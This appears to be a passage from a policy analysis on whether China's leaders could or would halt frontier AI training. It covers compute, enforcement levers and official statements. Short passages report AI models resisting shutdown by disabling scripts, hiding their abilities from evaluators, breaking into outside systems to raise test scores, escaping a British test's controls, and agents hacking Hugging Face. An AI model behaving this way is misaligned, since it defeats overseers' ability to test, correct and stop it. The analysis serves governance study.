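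These decisions also didn't require the leadership to give up anything it badly wanted. Analysts expected robotaxis to become an 83.1 billion yuan business (about $12 billion) by 2030, but in 2026 neither Pony.ai nor WeRide had yet made a profit. Three months without new licences postponed a little of that growth. Most companion users could switch to another app, and Chinese companies had good chatbots of their own to replace ChatGPT.

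None of them restricted the training of more capable models either, though two came fairly close. The rules on humanlike AI forbid companies to train on sensitive conversations with users, but companies can still use their other data, and the rule applies equally to models of every size. The robotaxi freeze, if Bloomberg's account is right, stopped new test projects. Developers use road tests to find and correct their software's mistakes, but they could still use simulations and the cars already on the road.

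The approval system might discourage training indirectly, because a company has less reason to spend money on a model it may not be allowed to sell. There is little sign of this so far, with the CAC accepting about 50 services a month in 2026. The assessment also comes only after the company has built its model and wants to release it. Refusing the filing would therefore not remove a danger that came from the model's existence or from how the company's own staff used it.

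## What would it take to halt frontier AI in China?

A halt to frontier AI in China would have to apply to the people who train the models and the computers they use, because China's approval system for chatbots covers only finished ones. China's leaders would have only a handful of companies to stop, but those companies' computing power is spread across dozens of Chinese cities and, increasingly, abroad.

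### The developers and their computers

About eight Chinese companies were working near the frontier in late 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large internet companies that can pay for AI out of other income. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller and do little besides AI. Other companies train large models too. The delivery company Meituan says it trained one with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

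The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. The gap in hardware is much wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that this is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

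The internet companies own many of their data centres, and Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed. The three state telecom companies also rent out computing power, and China Telecom trains its own models. DeepSeek is planning a site of roughly one gigawatt at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, part of which could open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Huawei chips there to run models, not train them, TechNode (2026) reported.

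Moonshot and MiniMax rely more on rented chips, and the big companies rent abroad as well. China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that Tencent has leased 100,000 processors in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle. A White House adviser said in the summer that Moonshot had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to the same outlet's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

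ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most detailed public estimate of China's total compute, converting every type of chip into H100-equivalents by peak speed.

| Source of computing power | Best estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
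| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI companies seem to need, reached almost the same total. That method involved a lot of guesswork, so the agreement offers only limited support for the figure. Peak speed also overstates what Chinese chips can do if they perform worse in practice.

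Other estimates look much lower, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. On ChinaTalk's figures, the share without those chips is about 7% of a world total of 20 million. Adding smuggled chips brings the share to 9%, and adding rented ones brings it to 14%.

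Roughly two-thirds of the computing power that Chinese companies use is inside China, where officials could reach it. But Horinger holds less than 5% of that domestic share, and the rest is scattered. By mid-2024 companies and governments had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres across all of China's regions, according to Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), which cites a government-affiliated institute.

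### The points of control

The government could stop the supply of new chips within days. It controls customs, and most domestic AI chips depend on a few factories and on scarce high-bandwidth memory. In November 2026 it was already withholding approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. But chips already installed would keep working for years. Beijing may be able to find smuggled chips more easily than Washington can. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, so importers apparently declared servers to Chinese customs that had been hidden from American officials. Workstation chips would be harder to track because companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of one forthcoming Nvidia model.

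State-owned grid companies control the electricity and could disconnect a large data centre within hours. A site as big as Horinger, whose computers draw about 170 megawatts, can't be hidden. Epoch AI used satellite images of its cooling towers and parked cars to work out when each building opened. A few hundred chips in a university building, however, would use too little power to attract attention. Many data centres both train models and run them for customers, so cutting the power would also shut down chatbots and business software, and officials would probably keep this measure for operators who refused to cooperate.

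Local and provincial authorities issue permits for new data centres and could stop immediately, but this would affect training only gradually. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average to go from an empty shell to full operation, so those already under construction would keep adding capacity unless officials also stopped the work.

Cloud companies know which customers have reserved thousands of chips for weeks at a time, and they could close an account in minutes. Officials could therefore quickly stop a start-up that rents its computers. Stopping Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would be harder, because they run clouds and train their own models, so they would be policing themselves.

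Chinese inspectors have no authority in a Malaysian data centre. They would have to order the Chinese tenant to stop, which should usually work with a company whose founders, staff and main business are in China. A large training run can take place entirely inside one foreign data centre. This weakens ChinaTalk's argument that delays in sending data over long distances would probably keep Chinese companies from using rented foreign chips for such runs. Tencent also told investors that losing access to rented foreign chips could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model.

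Washington's November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese clients could block much of the chip access that is beyond Beijing's reach. Exporters also need an American licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. But companies can act before such rules take effect. A week before the rental rule took effect, some Chinese firms were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad because they expected tighter limits, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). News of a coming halt in China might cause a similar rush.

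Officials could summon the heads of all eight developers in an afternoon and tell them to move their training teams to other work. The government already requires some researchers to get permission to travel. But researchers who stay can keep developing ideas on a small computer, and officials have much less power over Chinese researchers employed abroad.

Cutting funding would work more slowly and less evenly. The government could tell state funds and banks to stop supporting large models, and start-ups would feel this within months. But Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could keep paying for a long time, since their combined capital spending may reach about $104 billion in 2026. Lenders can still react quickly to a new rule. After the American restrictions, bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

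### Weights that are already public

The last point of control is the publication of a model's weights, the trained parameters, which anyone can then download and run. Officials can easily stop a new release because the company only has to keep its files private. In July 2026 they talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

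In October the government proposed export controls on the weights and source code of advanced models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reported that companies have had to register such exports since 16 October. The draft doesn't cover open-source technology that is already public, and it offers simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. In November, Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

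The China Media Project, a research group on Chinese media and politics, had argued that Xi's promises of open-source cooperation made it impossible for China to reverse course. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not settled the balance. The export proposal and Alibaba's decision fit Webster's view better, though one company withholding one model hardly amounts to a reversal.

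China could order its own websites to delete the model weights they host, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded around the world. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026, is built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries, and they would still have the model after a halt in China.

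### What would continue without large training runs

A halt on large training runs would leave a lot of AI work unaffected. Companies could still run their existing models and adapt them to particular tasks with modest extra training. Most companies that put AI into their products would be barely affected. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, said that very few of them train specialized models and that those who do don't need very powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

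Research on algorithms would be much harder to stop. Researchers can test many ideas on small models before a large training run, and some of those ideas make training more efficient. If researchers kept working during a pause, the next large model could need less computing power to reach the same standard. The pause would then delay progress by less than its official length.

To stop small training runs and research as well, the government would have to search laboratories, offices and rented servers across the country and decide which kinds of programming to forbid. It has never managed anything similar with tutors, who are easier to detect because they have to meet their pupils.

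### Which precedent fits best

| | Platforms | Tutoring | Crypto mining | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of operators | A few dozen large ones | Many thousands of companies and countless individuals | Many, of all sizes | About eight leading developers and many smaller ones |
| Visibility | High | High for companies, low for individuals | High for big mines close up, low from a distance | High for large data centres, low for research |
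| Mobility | Low, because their users are in China | High, because a tutor needs only a room | High, because machines can move | Low for data centres, higher for staff and rented computing |
| Demand | Strong | Strong | Depends on the price of bitcoin | Strong, though existing models meet some of it |
| Local officials' stake | Jobs and taxes, mostly in a few big cities | Small | Income from spare power and buildings | Subsidized data centres in more than 30 cities |
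| The state's own stake | Growth and innovation | Very small | Small, though some state bodies mined | Very large: growth, military strength and rivalry with the United States |

The platform campaign is the best guide to stopping large training runs, because in both cases the state faces a few well-known companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, that need its approval for almost everything they do. One important difference is that Beijing restrained the platforms but let them stay in business. Engineers who lost their main project would have more reason to leave or to continue in secret than Alibaba's managers had after a fine.

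Like AI, Bitcoin mining needs chips and cheap electricity, but it is easier to hide because the machines can work separately, so an operator can spread them among many small sites. Frontier training normally needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, working on the same task for weeks. Algorithmic research is more like tutoring, because the essential skill is in people's heads.

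The state has a larger stake in AI than it had in any of these precedents, so military and state laboratories would be the hardest for a civilian regulator to halt. The People's Liberation Army answers to the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and the CAC has no authority to inspect it. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023. Under military-civil fusion, private companies and universities also do defence work. A company could claim that a training run was secret military research, and a CAC inspector might not have the clearance to check.

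Xi could solve the legal problem by giving the same order to the government and the army, but he would still depend on the army to report its own violations. State laboratories probably have less computing power than the leading companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that AI supercomputers in private industry had outpaced those in government and academia. But if a halt covered only civilian developers, their chips and researchers could move to military projects.

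### A six-month order, step by step

Suppose the State Council imposed a six-month ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. China's draft export controls use the same figure as one of their criteria, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its fastest, using 8-bit numbers. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, which halves the speed, and a large run might achieve 35% of that lower speed, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip. At that rate, about 37,000 chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The whole Horinger site could do it in about six weeks.

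| Limit on a training run | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in 90 days | In six months | Power for the 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 37,000 | 18,000 | 78 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,700 | 1,800 | 8 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 370 | 180 | 0.8 MW |

These are rough calculations, and the power column assumes Huawei chips as efficient as those at Horinger. Enforcement quickly gets harder as the limit falls. With a limit of 10²⁶, inspectors could ignore any isolated group of fewer than about 18,000 H100-equivalents, because it could not reach the limit before the order expired, but with a limit of 10²⁴ they would have to look for clusters that fit in one room.

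The higher limit, 10²⁶ FLOP, would be easier to enforce but would allow a lot of advanced work. A common estimate of training compute is six times the model's active parameters times the number of text fragments in its training data. For DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the limit. Newer models are larger, and Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, but some leading Chinese models might still fall below the limit.

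The draft export controls also cover models with at least two trillion parameters and models that rank among the world's top ten. Inspectors could check the parameter count before training begins, though a company could make its model slightly smaller to stay under the threshold. They couldn't use the ranking to stop a training run, because a model can't be ranked until it has been trained.

Inspectors could begin by asking developers and cloud companies to declare every large cluster, then compare the answers with customs, sales and electricity records. At each site, they could count the servers and read the logs that show which jobs used which chips. They could also examine the copies of a model that engineers save during training. Inspectors could not identify training from electricity records alone, because running a popular chatbot can also keep thousands of chips busy all day.

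Halting frontier AI in China would require many more technical inspectors than the current system seems to need. China relies on obligations on developers, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

Companies would also look for loopholes in the order's wording. A developer could stop a run just below the limit, rename the model and continue training it as a new one, so the order would have to count all the computing power used since training first began. It would also have to cover linked data centres, as the new American rental rule does. Reinforcement learning would be especially hard to classify, because the model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the best, so much of the work looks like ordinary use.

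Cities that have paid for data centres and need tenants would be the least likely to comply with a halt. Their officials would have little reason to ask what a good customer was computing. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that the central government encouraged cities to build ahead of demand and that local governments responded with subsidies. The China Media Project notes that provincial governments have often put growth ahead of safety rules.

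Those officials would have less to lose than the ones who protected Bitcoin miners, though. Chinese demand for AI chips in 2026 is more than five million, while domestic supply is about 3.5 million, according to China Money Network, so a data centre that stopped training could probably rent its chips to companies that wanted to run existing models. Developers would be more tempted to break the rules, since a company that secretly kept training could gain six months on every competitor that obeyed.

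The order would also need to cover data center construction. Epoch AI expects another building to open at Horinger in December 2026, raising the site's capacity from 81,000 to 104,000 H100-equivalents. If such projects continued during the pause, developers would resume training with more chips than before and could make up some of the lost time.

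## Would China's leaders restrain frontier AI for safety?

China's leaders have said publicly that humans could lose control of AI, but none of them is known to have proposed a pause in training. They could probably stop the largest training runs for a while, because few companies can carry them out. It is harder to judge whether they would want to, since the evidence is mostly speeches and documents of very unequal weight. Statements by Xi Jinping and the Politburo count most, followed by those of ministries, standards committees and academic advisers. The state can overrule promises made by companies, and newspaper editorials are not commitments.

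### Xi and the Politburo

In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, a meeting at which an outside expert lectures the party's top leaders. Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He spent more of his speech on making China self-reliant in chips and software and on using AI in industry.

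The lecturer was the computer scientist Zheng Nanning. Three months later, he warned a conference in Shanghai that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, reported the warning in its newsletter *Special Edition*. Zheng's Politburo lecture is not public, so it is unclear whether he gave the leaders the same warning.

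Xi went further in July 2026, telling the World AI Conference that governments must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control". The quotation appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects only encouraging statements. MIRI is an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to developing superhuman AI. The memo also quotes Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, who warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. On 19 November 2026 Xi told Donald Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

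Xi's remarks on AI safety are the most authoritative in China, but they are also among the vaguest. He has not said which abilities would make a model too dangerous or who would decide. Most of the remarks were for foreign audiences, when China wanted a bigger role in writing global AI rules. The Politburo session is better evidence of what the leaders believe, because Xi was addressing his colleagues.

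Xi accepted one specific limit in November 2024, when he agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. He probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither country is known to have wanted AI to have that control.

### Ministries, emergency plans and the missing AI law

China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside hazards such as earthquakes and epidemics. A standards body later issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but they mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Both documents show that officials think a serious AI accident is possible, but preparing for one requires much less sacrifice than slowing development to prevent it.

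The ministries have asked more of companies that make AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, and users must keep the final say over decisions, CNA reported. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents did this in July, when they broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

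These rules govern how an agent behaves once it exists and leave companies free to train more capable ones.

China still has no comprehensive AI law. The government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into legislation. That wording suggests a bill is not close. The legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but the clause imposed no new legal requirements.

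### The safety governance framework

The most detailed official account of frontier risks is the safety framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance. TC260 published the third edition on 14 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

| Edition | What it says about losing control |
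|---|---|
| September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| September 2026 | AI already tends towards recursive self-improvement, and some models have resisted shutdown |

By 2026, the committee TC260 believed that events it had described two years earlier as possible had begun. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke into outside systems to improve their test scores. The committee wrote that whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance", as translated in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

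The same document calls innovation and development the "first priority". Under its principles, regulators should tolerate new technology and leave room for mistakes, but also act promptly against risks to national security or human survival. None of the five principles limits how capable a model may become.

TC260 also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. By this definition, a country can become less safe by falling behind, so an official could use the framework to argue for building more powerful models.

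The framework is guidance that companies don't have to follow, but officials can make guidance mandatory, as they did with the tests for public chatbots. Officials also have a commercial reason to take the framework seriously. According to the China Media Project, an official commentary said the 2025 edition would help win international trust and let Chinese AI expand abroad. That motive might make Beijing more likely to keep safety rules, but only those that don't hold its companies back.

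### Advisers and the safety network

In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, several leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). CnAISDA has no power to stop a company from training a model. The first detailed study of the network, by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), found that its main function was to represent China in international discussions.

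Its leaders include some of the Chinese scientists most worried about advanced AI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments. Beijing has therefore let people who favour restraint speak for China abroad, but it may not follow their advice at home.

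Researchers closer to the ministries seem less alarmed. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that humans could lose control of artificial general intelligence, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely to happen soon. The ranking predates the Hugging Face attack and may have changed since.

### What the companies have promised

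Some AI developers publish a frontier safety policy, which states what dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had done so by late 2025. They include the Emirati company G42 but none from mainland China.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, and the other signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. They also agreed to publish those thresholds, but Z.ai's absence from METR's list suggests that it had not. Seventeen Chinese companies signed separate commitments that December on matters such as safety teams and testing, though these were voluntary and much less specific.

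A few signs point to greater caution. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, wrote a framework with Concordia AI that requires testing models for extreme risks before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. In 2026 Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, according to a list of briefings in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. But Shanghai AI Lab is not among the leading developers, and a staged release limits who can use a model without affecting how the company trains it.

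The government could require all eight leading developers to test for dangerous abilities. It already makes them test their chatbots' political answers. It has not insisted on comparable tests for biological weapons or self-replication, and the reason seems to be a lack of will more than a lack of capacity.

### The rejection of American calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to "pace the frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Two days later, China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times compared it to the Cold War. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused unnamed parties of fearmongering.

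The government was more conciliatory the next day. Guo said that AI's rapid development had made safeguards against it "getting out of control" more important, and that China gave equal emphasis to development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

Amodei had also asked for tighter curbs on Chinese model makers to preserve the United States' lead. No Chinese government would have welcomed a slowdown on those terms. The rejection is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer that treated both countries equally, although it suggests that officials distrust American companies' motives.

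Senior Chinese scientists rejected the idea again in December 2026, at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount", said Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post. He argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gao sits on a national advisory committee on AI and lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, so his views probably reach people with power.

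Gao made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, and said restrictions should target those. This exception could be very broad. TC260 has already described models that broke out of the environments their developers built for them, which sounds a lot like exceeding a design limit. Either some existing models already qualify, or Gao meant something narrower that he did not spell out. His test would also be hard to apply before training, because developers often discover what a model can do only after building it. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, similarly warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

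### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks but have not announced any limit on development. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Xi and Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel at their summit in Washington later that week, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

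On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

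Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on basic safety management, but this is thin evidence. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China promised more cooperation on AI, but that there was no major breakthrough. Trump said the same day that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

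By December the status of both the dialogue and the alert channel was unclear. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said at the Hong Kong forum that the two sides still had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report.

### The case that they would restrain AI

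The strongest reason to expect restraint is that the Communist Party wants to stay in power. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten the party's rule, so Beijing might accept limits out of self-interest, even without trusting Washington. An AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control, and the party has worked hard to suppress much weaker challengers.

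Some party officials seem to agree that AI is a political danger. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six main risks from AI in a September 2026 essay, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

The think tank itself offers a good reply. It suspects that the party feels in control of Chinese developers and worries more about an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors. Chen's essay fits this view, since he named American models as risks to China's infrastructure and called for stronger AI security. Leaders who think this way have reason to want restraint in the United States, but also to build powerful defensive AI of their own.

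MIRI is encouraged by the number of Chinese leaders who have called for international coordination. Alex Colville of the China Media Project would discount such statements because he thinks Beijing uses AI governance to raise its standing abroad. He expects "China first, not safety first" whenever the two conflict. Both could be right about the same speech, since a leader can worry about AI and also use the issue to raise China's standing.

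### The case that they would not

China's leaders have tied AI to economic growth and national power for nearly a decade. Colville points out that the State Council's 2017 plan put international standing ahead of security and growth among AI's benefits. In 2025 the State Council set a target of spreading AI through 70% of the economy and society within two years. To test how much safety mattered in practice, Colville and his colleagues used a simple trick to get DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to make fentanyl and anthrax. OpenAI closed their accounts after a single similar attempt.

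His tests are good evidence that the government had not made misuse a priority by late 2025. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if it thought a model might escape control, because safeguards against misuse by chemists and terrorists would not protect the party from that. Zhang's account of the platform campaign also shows that the leadership can end years of neglect within weeks of changing its mind.

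Rivalry with the United States is probably a bigger obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that China's leaders were "acutely concerned" about falling further behind, even as worry about AI safety grew. Advanced AI may soon help to plan military operations and attack computer networks, so a country that stopped alone might risk its security. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

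The Center for American Progress replies that Bessent was assuming China would not cooperate, and that the American position might change if China agreed to. The reply is somewhat persuasive, because each government currently cites the other as its reason for continuing. But it supports restraint only as part of a deal, not unilateral restraint by Beijing.

Many Chinese officials and experts also believe they can manage the risks without slowing down. Gong Ke argued in Hong Kong that AI is an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable natural force. He compared it to civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with constant innovation. Zeng Yi has answered this view most directly, saying that nobody has scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe. Aviation engineers can also test a wing until it breaks and learn from the wreckage, but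 AI developers learn much less from a model that hides its abilities during tests, as TC260 says some have.

### Four situations

The leadership's choice would depend on what had happened. The likely responses in this table are inferences from the precedents, and no Chinese official has forecast them.

| Situation | Closest precedents | Strength of the precedents | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
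| An accident in China | The robotaxi freeze and the Wenzhou crash | Fairly strong for products, weak for training | A few months without new releases |
| A threat to political control | The removal of ChatGPT resellers and the approval of chatbots | Strong for public access, weak for training | Tighter control over users and companies |
| A verified US slowdown | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | Very weak | Negotiation and perhaps a partial match |
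| A warning without an accident | The 2023 delay to chatbots and early warnings about nuclear power | Moderate | More tests and rules while training continues |

### After an accident in China

If an AI agent made by a Chinese company shut down hospital computers in several cities, the authorities would probably suspend the product within days, inspect the whole industry and punish some executives. They reportedly stopped issuing robotaxi licences within weeks after cars blocked traffic, and they would be unlikely to do less if patients died.

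It is much less certain that China's leaders would pause training. After Fukushima, China stopped approving new reactors but kept building those already under way. Similarly, the Cyberspace Administration of China could stop accepting new chatbots while companies kept training the next ones. To pause training as well, the leaders would have to believe that building such models was dangerous in itself. The most persuasive evidence would be an accident during training, before the company had released anything.

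China's leaders would also have to accept losing ground to the United States. The earlier pauses are a poor guide here because no rival stood to gain much from them. A training pause of a few months after a deadly accident seems possible, but a longer one seems unlikely unless American companies paused too.

China's leaders might not hear about an AI accident. People in Wuhan could see the stalled robotaxis, but only the staff of one company might know that a model had copied itself to another server. Officials have tried to hide bad news before, as they did after the Wenzhou train crash. Mandatory incident reporting, which Gong Ke has called for, would address this problem, although companies would still have reasons to keep quiet.

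### If AI threatened political control

The party would act fastest if people used AI against it, for example to organize protests or spread banned information. Regulators moved quickly against ChatGPT's resellers in 2023, and they could withdraw a Chinese chatbot within hours.

The response would probably stop there. Stronger models can help the party censor and monitor people, so it would want to keep them from the public without giving them up. The platform campaign suggests that if a private company seemed to be gaining too much power from its models, the state would discipline the founder and take more control of the company. It might move the best researchers and chips to a state laboratory, which would redirect frontier AI without slowing it.

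Only a threat from the model itself would give the party a political reason to stop training. The leaders would have to believe they could not control a system their own companies had built and their own regulators had tested. Zhang's research on platforms suggests that subordinates would be slow to warn them of this.

### If the United States verifiably slowed down

A verified American slowdown would remove the best argument against Chinese restraint, that China would fall behind. Beijing has also indicated its conditions for AI talks through the state broadcaster CCTV, which published two in late August or early September 2026. Washington would have to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and prove that any rules applied equally to its own companies, with independent audits. The Center for American Progress considers these conditions a reasonable starting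 point and thinks American law already partly meets the second.

But a slowdown would also give China a chance to catch up. Beijing might let its companies keep training until they closed the gap, then offer to stop. It could also demand an end to chip controls before agreeing to one, since it regards them as part of the same problem.

No Chinese precedent closely matches this situation. Xi's agreement with Biden to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons shows that he will accept a mutual limit on AI, but it required little of China and apparently had no means of verification. In 2026 Altman and Amodei said that their companies had slowed their internal development, and China did not respond by slowing its own. This is also weak evidence, because outsiders could not verify the slowdown and Washington had not ordered it.

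China might sign an agreement and then fail to keep it. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Chinese cases from technology, finance and energy to argue that a treaty could fail when domestic agencies have to enforce it. A limit on the largest training runs would be less likely to fail this way than most limits, because so few companies could break it. On balance, a verified American slowdown would make Chinese restraint considerably more likely than it is now, but this is also the scenario with the least evidence.

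### After a warning without an accident

A warning could come from Chinese scientists or from tests showing that a model could improve itself without human help. The CAC held back chatbots in 2023 and restricted AI companions in 2026 without any single dramatic accident. So regulators do act on warnings, at least when this only means delaying a product.

China's leaders have been much slower to act when a warning threatened something they wanted. Officials' early warnings about nuclear reactors had little effect until the Fukushima accident, and those about Ant had little effect until Jack Ma's speech.

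Beijing has already had several warnings about AI. The attack on Hugging Face was a foreign accident, like Fukushima, but China is known to have responded only with statements, new guidance and work on a standard. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British government test. That should have been harder to dismiss because the model was Chinese, but regulators have announced no pause in response.

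The difference may be that nobody died in these incidents, or that China feels it can't delay AI as it could delay nuclear power. Another alarming test result would probably lead to more testing and perhaps limits on releasing open-weight models. A pause in training would require Xi himself to believe the warning, and he would need to hear it from someone he trusted more than the companies and ministries that wanted to continue.
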